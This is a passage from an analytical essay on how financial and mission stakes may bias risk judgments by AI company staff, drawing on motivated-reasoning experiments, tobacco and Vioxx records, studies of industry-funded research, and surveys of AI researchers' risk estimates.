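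If Mayraz is right, a company cannot remove the bias by raising the penalty for mistakes. But £5 is a small penalty, and *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) cites several studies in which rewards or reminders to be accurate reduced motivated reasoning to some degree. Mayraz's result is also probably less certain than it looks, because the calculations treat students in the same session as independent of one another. Each of the 12 sessions consisted entirely of Farmers or entirely of Bakers, so a quirk of one session could be mistaken for an effect of the role.

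An attempt to repeat the experiment failed. In *Farmers and Bakers*, Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) divided 181 online participants into Farmers, Bakers and a neutral group. The Bakers' predictions were $427 higher than the Farmers', the reverse of the original result. But the paper describes only an $8 fee for taking part and a $10 reward for an accurate prediction, with no payment that depended on the price of wheat. If the profits were hypothetical, the Farmers had little reason to hope for a high price. The paper also reports standard errors of zero for its main comparison, which can't be right. I therefore consider the failed replication a mild reason to doubt the original result.

 

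The same researchers also asked cattle producers, acting as buyers or sellers, to predict the market prices of bulls. The producers were too optimistic despite knowing their trade, but the bias disappeared when they received breeding data on the animals. This fits Mayraz's finding that the bias shrinks as uncertainty falls.

### Seeing the commission first

Financial advisers who earn a commission on one product may recommend it because they are greedy or because they have persuaded themselves that it is the better one. Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, separated these explanations by varying when advisers learned about the commission. Advisers who learned about it before judging the products gave more self-serving advice than those who learned about it afterward. Greed alone wouldn't produce this difference, because both groups knew about the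 commission when they gave their advice.

Two of these researchers, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, then studied the effect on a much larger scale in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023). In their experiment, 9,323 advisers recommended one of two products to a client. Product A had a 60 percent chance of paying $2, so it was worth $1.20 on average. Product B was equally likely to be good, with an 80 percent chance of paying $2, or bad, with a 40 percent chance. Advisers saw one random draw from B before making a recommendation. One of the products carried a 15-cent commission, which advisers earned if they recommended it.

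This design has a correct answer for each draw. After a draw of $2, the probability that B is good rises from 1/2 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 2/3, and B is worth about $1.33. After a draw of $0, the probability falls to 1/4, and B is worth $1.00. An honest adviser therefore recommends B after a $2 draw and A after a $0 draw. The adviser has a conflict of interest when the commission is on the other product.

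When the order was random, advisers who saw the draw before learning about their commission were more likely to put the client's interest ahead of a conflicting commission. They didn't have to write down a judgment before learning about the commission, so forming one mentally was enough to help. In another experiment, advisers could say which order they preferred, and they got it 75 percent of the time. About 30 percent were willing to give up part of their earnings to see the draw first, and 41 percent to see the commission first. Among those who said they worked in finance or law, 55 percent chose to see the draw first when the choice cost nothing.

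Among advisers who faced a conflict and got the order they wanted, those who saw the commission first were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them than those who saw the draw first. This gap combines the effect of the order with differences between the people who chose each order. Among advisers who got the order they had not wanted, there was no gap. If the two effects are additive, they sum to about 20 points in the first group and cancel out in the second, so each accounts for about 10 points. Selection and the chance to deceive oneself would then matter about equally in this experiment.

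The advisers' stated beliefs shifted along with their advice. They reacted less to draws that conflicted with their commission. The order effect did not change significantly when the researchers multiplied the stakes by 10 or by 100, although only 110 people took part at the highest level, where the commission was still just $15.

### When others share the gain

Few experiments have tested whether a good cause biases beliefs. The closest well-known studies are about cheating. Wiltermuth (2011), in *Cheating more when the spoils are split*, ran four experiments in which people could exaggerate how well they had done on a task. They did so more often when they shared the proceeds with someone else, even an anonymous stranger, than when they kept everything. In three of the four, sharing also made the exaggeration seem less unethical to them. Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2013), in *Self-serving altruism?*,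 found in three experiments that people cheated more when others benefited, and even more as the number of people benefiting grew.

Journals have since retracted other papers that Gino co-wrote because of evidence that someone had altered the data. Gino denies altering it. The retractions do not concern the 2013 experiments, but Wiltermuth's results are safer to rely on.

Even if both findings are sound, they tell us only indirectly about beliefs about risk. A person who solves seven puzzles and claims ten knows that the true number is seven, and the incentive changes only how acceptable the lie seems. The direct parallel at an AI company would be deliberate spin for the good of the mission. To show that a mission incentive causes motivated reasoning, an experiment would have to pay a charity instead of the participant when wheat prices rise, and see whether the participant predicts higher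 prices.

### Wishes and prior beliefs

Expectations can lead people to the same conclusions as wishes, a difficulty that Hutmacher and colleagues call the observational equivalence problem.

Suppose two reviewers see an alarming test score that is five times as likely if the model has crossed the threshold as if it has not. The first reviewer previously thought there was a 5 percent chance that the model had crossed it, and should now raise that to 21 percent. The second started at 40 percent and should now be at 77 percent. They will probably vote differently, although both have updated correctly. If the first happens to own shares in the company and the second does not, an outsider will be unable to tell this disagreement from one caused by motivated reasoning.

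The first reviewer may also have good reason to check the test more carefully, because a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake than an expected one. On this view, some of what psychologists call bias is sensible skepticism. The usual reply, which Hutmacher and colleagues also set out, is that this skepticism is only as justified as the earlier belief it rests on. Someone who formed that belief by listening to sources they found agreeable can't treat it as a neutral starting point.

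The objection applies most strongly to studies that compare people who already disagree, such as supporters and opponents of gun control who rate the same research. It applies much less to the experiments with plaintiffs, auditors, agents, wheat prices and commissions, because they assigned stakes at random. The commission experiments also have a known correct answer, whereas in many studies nobody can say what an unbiased response would be.

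But random assignment doesn't show how the stake took effect. Plaintiffs and agents may have been biased by arguing for a side. The wheat experiment rules that out, but one attempt to replicate it failed. The lawsuit experiment has a better replication record, although the explanation for its result is less certain. The commission experiments had large samples and gave participants no case to argue, but they mainly measure advice.

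Another approach is to measure wishes and beliefs separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto, in which participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, and some participants did so without knowing its results. Both wishes and prior beliefs biased the ratings. But people may say that a policy works because they support it, so the two measurements are not fully independent.

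Hutmacher and colleagues consider the basic effect robust because researchers have found it repeatedly with different topics and methods, though they would like more systematic replications of the core findings. These repeated results support the existence of the effect more than any explanation of its cause, because a study that does not separate wishes from prior beliefs will have the same flaw when it is repeated.

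### From an hour in the laboratory to months in a company

The experiments give little reason to think that expertise or good intentions protect a safety team from bias. The auditors were biased even though they were professionals, and so were the agents, even though they tried to be impartial and were offered a reward for succeeding. The bias was larger where the evidence was less clear, as it is when a model scores close to a capability threshold.

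A committee does not necessarily solve the problem either, because voting can cancel errors in different directions but magnifies a small error that everybody shares. Suppose each of the six reviewers has a 50 percent chance of judging a borderline model safe, and it takes four votes to launch. If they judge independently, the launch goes ahead 34 percent of the time. If a shared stake raises each reviewer's chance to 58 percent, the same 8-point shift as among the auditors, the launch goes ahead 50 percent of the time.

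The size of the effects does not transfer to AI companies, because the students in the wheat experiment stood to gain or lose a few pounds, while an Anthropic employee may have $10 million in shares. Mayraz's formula makes the bias proportional to the stake, which would give absurd results at that scale, so the relationship must level off somewhere, but nobody knows where. When Mayraz halved the stake, the gap fell from £495 to £260, but too few students took part to show that the drop was real.

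More time could either weaken or strengthen the bias. Participants in these experiments made their judgments in one sitting and had no chance to gather more evidence. A safety team can run another test, and Mayraz notes that better information should reduce both the uncertainty and the bias. But a team with months to work also has longer to build the kind of justification that Kunda described, and it decides which tests to run. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realize how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. The theory grew out of the failures of American auditing, where such conflicts can last for years, so an hour-long experiment can't test it properly.

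The finding about order is the easiest to apply, although only in part. Employees can't forget that they own shares or believe in the mission, but they can grade a model's answers before they learn which model wrote them or which grade would delay a launch. In the lawsuit experiment, people needed that ignorance only until they finished reading. A team that designs its own tests and watches the results arrive over several months would find it much harder to stay ignorant.

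## What tobacco and drug company records show

Tobacco and drug companies spent decades judging the safety of products that earned them billions of dollars. Researchers have compared hundreds of studies that companies paid for with studies they didn't, and courts have forced some companies to hand over internal documents, which sometimes show what staff believed at the time. Nobody assigned the companies' financial stakes at random, so this evidence can't isolate the effect of those stakes the way the wheat-price experiment tried to.

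### Who pays and what the study finds

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of research on passive smoking. Of the 31 written by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After adjustment for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review status, the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 88 times as high for articles with industry ties, and none of the other factors predicted the conclusion. The estimate is very imprecise, with a range of 16 to 476, because only two articles with ties reached the other conclusion.

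The reviewers could all read much the same studies, so different data can't explain much of this gap. Selection might explain a lot of it, because tobacco companies looked for scientists who already doubted the evidence. These figures don't show whether reviewers had doubts before they took the money or developed them afterward.

The same problem arises in a dispute over calcium-channel antagonists, a class of blood-pressure drugs. In the mid-1990s some researchers argued that these drugs caused heart attacks. Stelfox and colleagues (1998), in *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, sorted articles on the controversy by the position they took and asked their authors about their finances. They found that 96 percent of supportive authors had financial relationships with a manufacturer of these drugs, compared with 60 percent of neutral authors and 37 percent of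 critical authors. The manufacturers may have changed these doctors' minds, or they may have hired doctors who already liked the drugs.

The supporters also turned out to be at least partly right. In 2002, the ALLHAT trial of more than 33,000 patients found that amlodipine, a long-acting drug of this class, led to no more heart attacks than an older diuretic, but did lead to more heart failure. The original worry was mainly about short-acting versions. Anyone who dismissed every author with a financial tie would have ignored most of the people who were right about amlodipine and heart attacks.

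Controversies like these attract attention because they are extreme. The best source for an average across medicine is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review in which Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing sponsored with unsponsored studies of drugs and medical devices. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 unsponsored studies were favorable on each measure, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would find that the product worked and 67 would reach a favorable conclusion. Conclusions also matched the results less often in sponsored studies. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, the closest parallel to AI risk, and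 could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

A ratio of 1.3 is much smaller than the one for passive smoking, where articles with industry ties were about seven times as likely to find no harm. Kunda's theory would predict a difference in this direction, because a drug trial has a protocol and a measured result, whereas the writer of a review can decide which studies to trust. Nutrition research also leaves much room for interpretation, and studies with ties to the meat industry were 16 times more likely to favor meat products, according to *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* These are different measures from different fields, though, and selection may also vary between them.

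### How a study can favor its sponsor without fraud

Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored drug trials did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment), so sloppy methods don't explain the drug results. The checks cover whether researchers carried out a trial properly, but not whether somebody chose the question because it would give a convenient answer. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several points at which a sponsor can influence a study, from framing the question to wording the conclusion.

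The company can start by choosing a comparison that favors its new drug. The drug will probably look more effective against a low dose of a rival, and it will seem to have milder side effects against a high dose. Heres and colleagues (2006) studied trials that compared newer antipsychotics directly with one another. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in about 90 percent of the company-sponsored trials. The title of their paper begins *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. Those three results can't all reflect which drug is best, but an honest researcher could have produced any of them.

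A company can also make a drug look better by choosing which outcomes to emphasize. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to help on any one measure. If the company tracks five unrelated measures, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. But Lundh and colleagues found no more sign of selective outcome reporting in sponsored trials than in others, so it may not account for much of the difference.

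Whoever analyzes a drug trial has to decide which patients and events to count. For example, 30 people given a new drug might have heart attacks, compared with 20 given a placebo, but ten of the 30 had stopped taking the drug weeks earlier because they felt unwell. If the company counts only heart attacks during treatment, each group has 20 and the drug looks harmless. This rule is reasonable in that a drug is less likely to cause a heart attack in someone who no longer takes it, but it's also reasonable to object that the drug may have made those ten people ill in the first place.

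Finally, a company may not publish a disappointing trial. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files on the results of 74 trials. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 3 were published as not positive. A doctor who read the journals would therefore have seen 48 apparently positive trials out of 51, while the FDA had judged only 38 of 74 positive. Companies now have to register many trials in advance, which makes unpublished ones easier to notice.

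Some of the people who left drug trials unpublished weren't hiding anything. Antidepressants that work often fail to beat a placebo in individual trials, so a manager who believed in a drug could easily blame a poor result on the trial. The reviewers at the invented AI company dismissed their two alarming test scores in much the same way.

### What tobacco companies knew

By 1950, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had published an article linking smoking to lung cancer. In 1954, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that supporting science was better than shunning it, because funding skeptical scientists could keep the controversy going. The committee introduced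 itself in newspapers across the country with an advertisement that included the sentence "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."

Some of the companies' scientists had reached a different view. Eleven months before the advertisement, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had surveyed the published research and written that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958, three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories and reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, wrote in 1962 that the evidence against cigarettes was "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant." The next year, Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote that his company was "in the business of selling nicotine,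 an addictive drug."

In December 1970, Helmut Wakeham, the head of research at Philip Morris, wrote that although the industry's research council was said to exist to find the truth about smoking, the industry was really interested in "evidence which we believe denies the allegation" that smoking causes disease. Less than a month later, the company's chairman, Joseph Cullman, said on national television, "We do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous; we don't accept that." In 1972, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, praised its long-running strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it." The industry also sent doctors a newsletter that included a story headlined "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men." The epidemiologist David Michaels describes the newsletter in a National Academies volume on sponsored research.

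The US government sued nine tobacco manufacturers and two trade organizations in 1999. On August 17, 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had broken civil racketeering laws by lying for decades about the dangers of smoking. In her 1,683-page opinion, she wrote that they had sold their products "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success" (quoted in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2016). She also found that they controlled the nicotine in cigarettes while publicly denying it (summarized by the campaign group Clear The Air). Her remedies included disbanding several of the industry's trade or research associations and making public the documents the companies had to produce in American smoking lawsuits for the next 15 years (Tobacco Control Laws, *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*, 2006).

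Most of this looks like concealment. Wakeham knew that the industry wanted only one side of the evidence, and Panzer was proud of the industry's technique. Still, there was probably more self-deception in 1954 than in 1971. The historian Robert Proctor notes that as late as 1960 only about a third of American doctors thought the case against cigarettes was proven. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, argued in the late 1950s that a gene might cause both the urge to smoke and lung cancer. Fisher smoked a pipe and took consulting fees from the British industry, so he had motives to believe this, but he also had a real argument and made it without being told to.

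Knowledge was also spread unevenly within each company. A chemist who tested smoke on mice knew more than a sales executive, and the executive could avoid finding out, which is a form of denial in Bénabou's model. The appeals court that upheld Kessler's judgment in 2009 doubted that a court could infer a company's intent to deceive by combining facts that different employees had known separately. But it found enough evidence about the executives themselves to conclude that the deception was deliberate.

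What gets quoted from the archives is biased, because people who search millions of pages for a lawsuit or a book tend to pick the most damning ones. *INDRA* (2026) describes an AI tool that has recently made this searching easier, and one of its authors discloses work as an expert witness for people suing cigarette makers. A memo by a loyal employee who honestly thought the link unproven would be less likely to become famous. The damning memos still show that some senior people knew, but not what share of the staff did.

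### Vioxx and the convenient explanation

Merck's painkiller Vioxx is a harder case, and more useful for thinking about AI companies. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach bleeding. Vioxx, which went on sale in 1999, was supposed to be easier on the stomach because it blocked only one of the two enzymes that the older drugs block. Before the launch, scientists inside and outside Merck had noticed that the drug seemed to reduce a substance that prevents blood clots without reducing another that promotes them, which in theory could cause heart attacks.

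In the VIGOR trial, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems, 2.1 per 100 patients per year compared with 4.5. But 20 of them had heart attacks, compared with 4 of those on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, because people with painful arthritis need a painkiller, so it couldn't show on its own whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them.

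Edward Scolnick, Merck's head of research, saw the results in March 2000 and wrote to colleagues that the heart problems were "clearly there" and that the effect was "mechanism based as we worried it was." By the end of the month Merck was publicly offering the other explanation, that naproxen might have protected the patients who took it because it makes blood less likely to clot, somewhat as aspirin does.

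The hypothesis that naproxen protected the heart was reasonable, but if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about four of every five heart attacks. In the best-known trial of aspirin in healthy men, aspirin prevented 44 percent of first heart attacks. VIGOR had so few events that its figure was very uncertain, and naproxen's true effect could have been as small as 30 percent. A modest benefit from naproxen and some bad luck could therefore have produced the result. Merck also had some supporting evidence. In 2001 Konstam and colleagues, most of whom worked for Merck, pooled the company's trials and found more heart attacks, strokes and similar events on Vioxx than on naproxen, but no more than on a placebo.

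Later evidence contradicted Merck's position. In a trial called APPROVe, 2,586 people with a history of growths in the colon took either Vioxx or a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems affected 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, within days of learning this. Later that year, *Risk of Cardiovascular Events and Rofecoxib*, by Jüni and colleagues, combined the trials in the order their results had become available. By the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx already had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as patients on other treatments. A large share of those heart attacks occurred in VIGOR, so this didn't independently confirm the VIGOR result. But the paper also reviewed studies of naproxen in ordinary use and found that it reduced heart attacks by only about 14 percent, far too little to explain the VIGOR result.

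Critics think Merck hid the dangers of its painkiller Vioxx. In *What Have We Learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), Krumholz and colleagues argued that the company had known about the possible risk to the heart for years and had not designed its trials to measure it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* article on VIGOR, a trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen, reported 17 heart attacks on Vioxx instead of 20 and described the difference between the drugs as a lower rate on naproxen. The journal's editors complained in 2005 that at least two of the authors had known about the other three heart attacks well before publication. The authors replied, correctly, that these had happened after the planned cutoff date, but the cutoff for heart problems was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) found that Merck's internal analysis in 2001 of two trials in people with memory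 problems had shown significantly more deaths on Vioxx than on a placebo. Merck gave the FDA a count limited to deaths during or soon after treatment, which made the difference look smaller.

Merck's board commissioned a review from John Martin, a former federal judge, who concluded in 2006 that the company's managers had acted in good faith and had believed the naproxen explanation. Merck's actions fit that conclusion, since it kept running long trials against a placebo, which were likely to expose any danger, and withdrew the drug quickly when one did. Both sides had a financial interest, since Merck's board paid for Martin's review and Krumholz and some of his coauthors had been paid consultants to people suing Merck.

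Even if Martin was right about good faith, that rules out lying but not motivated reasoning. Scolnick first thought Vioxx was to blame. Within weeks, the company settled on an explanation that protected its product, though it had no trial comparing naproxen with a placebo to support that explanation. Scolnick may have changed his mind for good reasons, because placebo data from other trials were reassuring at the time. But the *New York Times* reported in 2004 that, according to slides for a May 2000 meeting of Merck executives, there was no compelling marketing need for a trial dedicated to heart risk. A company with tens of millions of potential customers should badly want that trial if it isn't sure which of two explanations is right. Motivated reasoning probably explains why so many of Merck's scientists found the naproxen theory convincing. It is a weaker explanation for the death counts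 Merck gave the FDA, which look closer to spin.

### Industry ties in AI research

The best-known comparison between tobacco and technology companies is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla. They argued that large technology companies fund universities for some of the same reasons tobacco companies did, including to improve their public image, influence which questions scientists ask, and find sympathetic academics. Among the computer science professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from these companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) repeats the comparison and adds the example of an article on AI policy in which five of the 17 authors had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies.

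Funding on this scale creates an opportunity for bias, but neither work tests whether the money changes conclusions. Barnes and Bero collected articles on passive smoking and compared the conclusions of people with and without industry ties. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI risk, though several recent studies come close.

In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the weaknesses that researchers admitted in 16,067 papers on language processing. They compared papers written entirely by people at large companies with papers by people who had no such affiliation. The two groups differed significantly on only one of 40 kinds of weakness. Company researchers were less likely to admit that they had covered a limited range of cases, such as only a few languages or models (57 percent of papers, compared with 64 percent). They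 mentioned potential misuse in 1.4 percent of papers and societal and ethical risks in 1.2 percent, compared with 1.6 and 1.5 percent for the other group.

If company researchers were generally reluctant to discuss the dangers of their work, this comparison should probably have shown a gap. But so few papers mention misuse that even a large relative difference could go unnoticed. The data are consistent with company researchers mentioning it half as often as the others, or considerably more often. Thaeprasit and colleagues identified large companies using the 2025 *Forbes* Global 2000, which covers only publicly traded firms. OpenAI and Anthropic were private then, so their papers would have counted in the comparison group. Three of the paper's six authors work at Google.

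Other studies find differences in the choice of topic. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles about social media in leading journals. They found from public records that 49 percent had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20 percent of all the articles revealed such a tie. Ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, which directs attention to users, and rare in research on how the platforms shape what people see, which directs attention to the product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had steered scientists toward the safer topic or funded scientists who already preferred it. They also didn't test whether researchers with ties reached different findings on the same topic.

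AI research has a similar but smaller imbalance. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on high-risk uses and harms of AI already in use, such as medical uses and misinformation. These made up 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. Only 6 of 1,527 company papers and 16 of 3,578 university papers studied how AI systems influence people's behavior, which looks more like a gap across the whole field than a sign of corporate bias.

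Researchers have directly compared industry-funded and independent results in medicine, because doctors need to know whether an AI tool works before they buy it. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pooled studies of software that detects fractures in X-rays. The software caught 94 percent of fractures in four industry-funded studies, compared with 89 percent in 11 studies without such funding. But it correctly cleared 86 percent of healthy bones in the funded studies, compared with 90 percent in the others. The margins of error overlap on both measures, so this is no evidence that the funded studies made the software look better overall. For stroke software, *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* found that the most favorable claims about one newer use often came from the manufacturers, while independent comparisons found the leading products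 about equally good.

A tool's developers can get better results than ordinary users do without misreporting anything. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses* points out that developers test a tool at its best when they prepare the samples, run the software and interpret its output themselves, and that the mistakes return when ordinary doctors use it. A company that tests its AI model for dangerous abilities has the opposite incentive, because it hopes for a low score and has a reason not to try too hard to bring those abilities out.

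Published papers alone can't show whether a company holds back unwelcome findings, because the company can decide what its researchers may publish, an issue in the dispute over OpenAI's economic research. To find out, researchers would need something like the FDA files that Turner and colleagues used.

### Where the tobacco comparison fails

The heads of AI companies tell the public that their product might kill everyone. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tobacco executives never did anything similar in the decades when they hid what they knew and told the public that cigarettes were safe. The analogy between the two industries is therefore wrong if it means that AI companies secretly know about the danger of AI in general and publicly deny it.

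The comparison with AI companies could still hold for particular products. A drug company readily admits that drugs can have dangerous side effects, and may even boast about how carefully it tests for them, while misjudging the evidence on its own best seller. An AI company's position is closer to Merck's in 2000 than to Philip Morris's in 1970. The company has an ambiguous test result, a reassuring explanation that might be true, a product it wants to sell, and staff who are mostly trying to do the right thing.

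The evidence on AI risk also differs from the evidence on smoking. By the early 1960s, scientists had followed large numbers of smokers for years and counted how many died. There is no comparable data on an AI catastrophe because none has happened, so someone at an AI company who puts the risk at 1 percent may honestly disagree with a colleague who puts it at 30 percent. This makes concealment harder to prove than it was for tobacco, and it makes motivated reasoning easier.

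Few people joined cigarette companies to protect the public from cigarettes. One exception was Jeffrey Wigand, later the industry's most famous whistleblower, who said he joined Brown & Williamson in 1989 to develop a safer cigarette. Similar motives are common at AI companies. They may make staff more willing to speak up about a danger than tobacco scientists were. They also give staff a reason to trust their employer that most tobacco scientists lacked, and the tobacco records can't show how strongly that reason influences them.

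*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* discusses a 1989 planning document showing that tobacco companies knew their voluntary codes on marketing and labeling didn't work. They promoted the codes anyway to head off binding laws and gain influence with governments. AI companies' safety policies also began as voluntary promises, which makes this part of the comparison hard to dismiss. Most of the people who wrote those policies probably meant them, but many outsiders gave tobacco companies the same benefit of the doubt for years, and only the internal papers settled the question. Lawsuits have made some AI company emails public, but nothing on the scale of the tobacco papers.

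Outsiders could also check Merck's explanation, which they can rarely do with an AI company's. Jüni and colleagues used published trials and FDA files to show that the naproxen theory was too weak, without needing to know whether anyone at Merck had believed it.

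## What AI company staff say about risk

Researchers can also ask AI company staff how dangerous they think the technology is. If having a stake in the answer leads people to understate the danger, staff should report less risk than equally well-informed people without that stake. Few surveys have compared these groups, and the largest survey of AI company staff was about something else.

### High expectations at Anthropic

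In August 2026, Anthropic asked its employees and a large sample of American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

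Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, describes how Anthropic collected the answers. An internal poll got replies from 1,334 employees across all departments. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Between 12 and 21 percent of the adults chose "don't know," depending on the question, and the analysis excluded them. Staff could skip a question but couldn't choose "don't know." That difference can't explain the gap between staff and the public, because even if every undecided adult had expected a Nobel-level discovery, the figure for adults would have been at most about 52 percent.

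Park gives no response rate for the staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it listed in November, so roughly a quarter of staff answered, or somewhat more if the company was smaller in August. The rest may have been busy or unwilling to tell their employer what they thought.

The survey measures how capable people expect AI to become and how they expect it to affect the economy, not how dangerous they think it is. According to Park, the median employee's answers imply that the US economy will grow by 17.1 percent in 2030, compared with 5.4 percent for the median adult. Shareholders in an AI company would want that growth, so a commercial incentive could have raised the staff's forecasts. But staff also use the newest models every day and may have better grounds for their forecasts. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do.

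Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in each group. Employees who wanted to think well of their product could have predicted the automation and denied the job losses, but on the whole they didn't. This is only mild evidence that staff are candid about harm, because Anthropic's leaders have publicly warned about job losses, and an employee can agree with them without doubting the company.

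### Industry and academia

Surveys of AI researchers cover danger, and some separate industry from academia. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. The table shows their average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

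| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

Industry researchers were slightly more relaxed than academics on the first two statements and slightly less relaxed on the others. The industry figures come from very few people. Field reports that 16.3 percent of respondents worked in industry, which would be 18 of the 111, but the published shares and averages fit a group of 14 much better, probably because some people quit before the question about their job. If two of those 14 had answered two points lower on the first statement, the gap with academics on it would have almost disappeared.

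The safety researchers were much more worried, but most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. People who worry about AI are more likely to apply to one, so selection could explain the difference. Field also found that the least concerned respondents tended to know the least about safety research, and suggested that unfamiliarity explains some of the skepticism. That may be right, but the correlations are weak, and people can also avoid reading about a danger they would rather not believe in.

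Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a much larger survey, in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The team sorted 3,718 answers by topic. Only about 3 percent named existential risk, with similar shares in industry and academia. Karanam doesn't give a response rate. He concludes that researchers are mostly not preoccupied with extinction, but their answers don't show how likely they think it is. A researcher who put the chance at 10 percent but worried even more about fake news would have been counted under misinformation.

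Neither survey is a good test of whether a stake affects beliefs, because "industry" covers far more than the companies building the most capable models. It includes, for example, a bank employee who builds fraud detectors and loses nothing if Anthropic has to delay a launch. Neither Field nor Karanam reports how many respondents worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

In 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 researchers who worked on long-term AI risk, including some at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 26 percent among people who said they worked at OpenAI and 70 percent among those at MIRI. Among everyone who named an employer other than MIRI, it was also 26 percent. On this evidence,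 OpenAI's researchers were no less worried than their peers outside MIRI, but only 27 people named an employer, so the OpenAI figure probably comes from a handful of people. The median was 35 percent among the 17 who didn't name an employer, some of whom may have worked at AI companies.

How the question is asked also matters. A second survey in 2021, by Sam Clarke and colleagues, left out OpenAI and DeepMind and got a median of 10 percent from 75 researchers on a broadly similar question. Bensinger let respondents enter any number, while Clarke's team offered a list with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal. A difference between company staff and outsiders is therefore hard to interpret unless both groups answer the same question in the same format.

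### Worried people who keep building

In September 2026, two senior researchers at Anthropic publicly gave their own views after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade." *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking personally, wrote that researchers only have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

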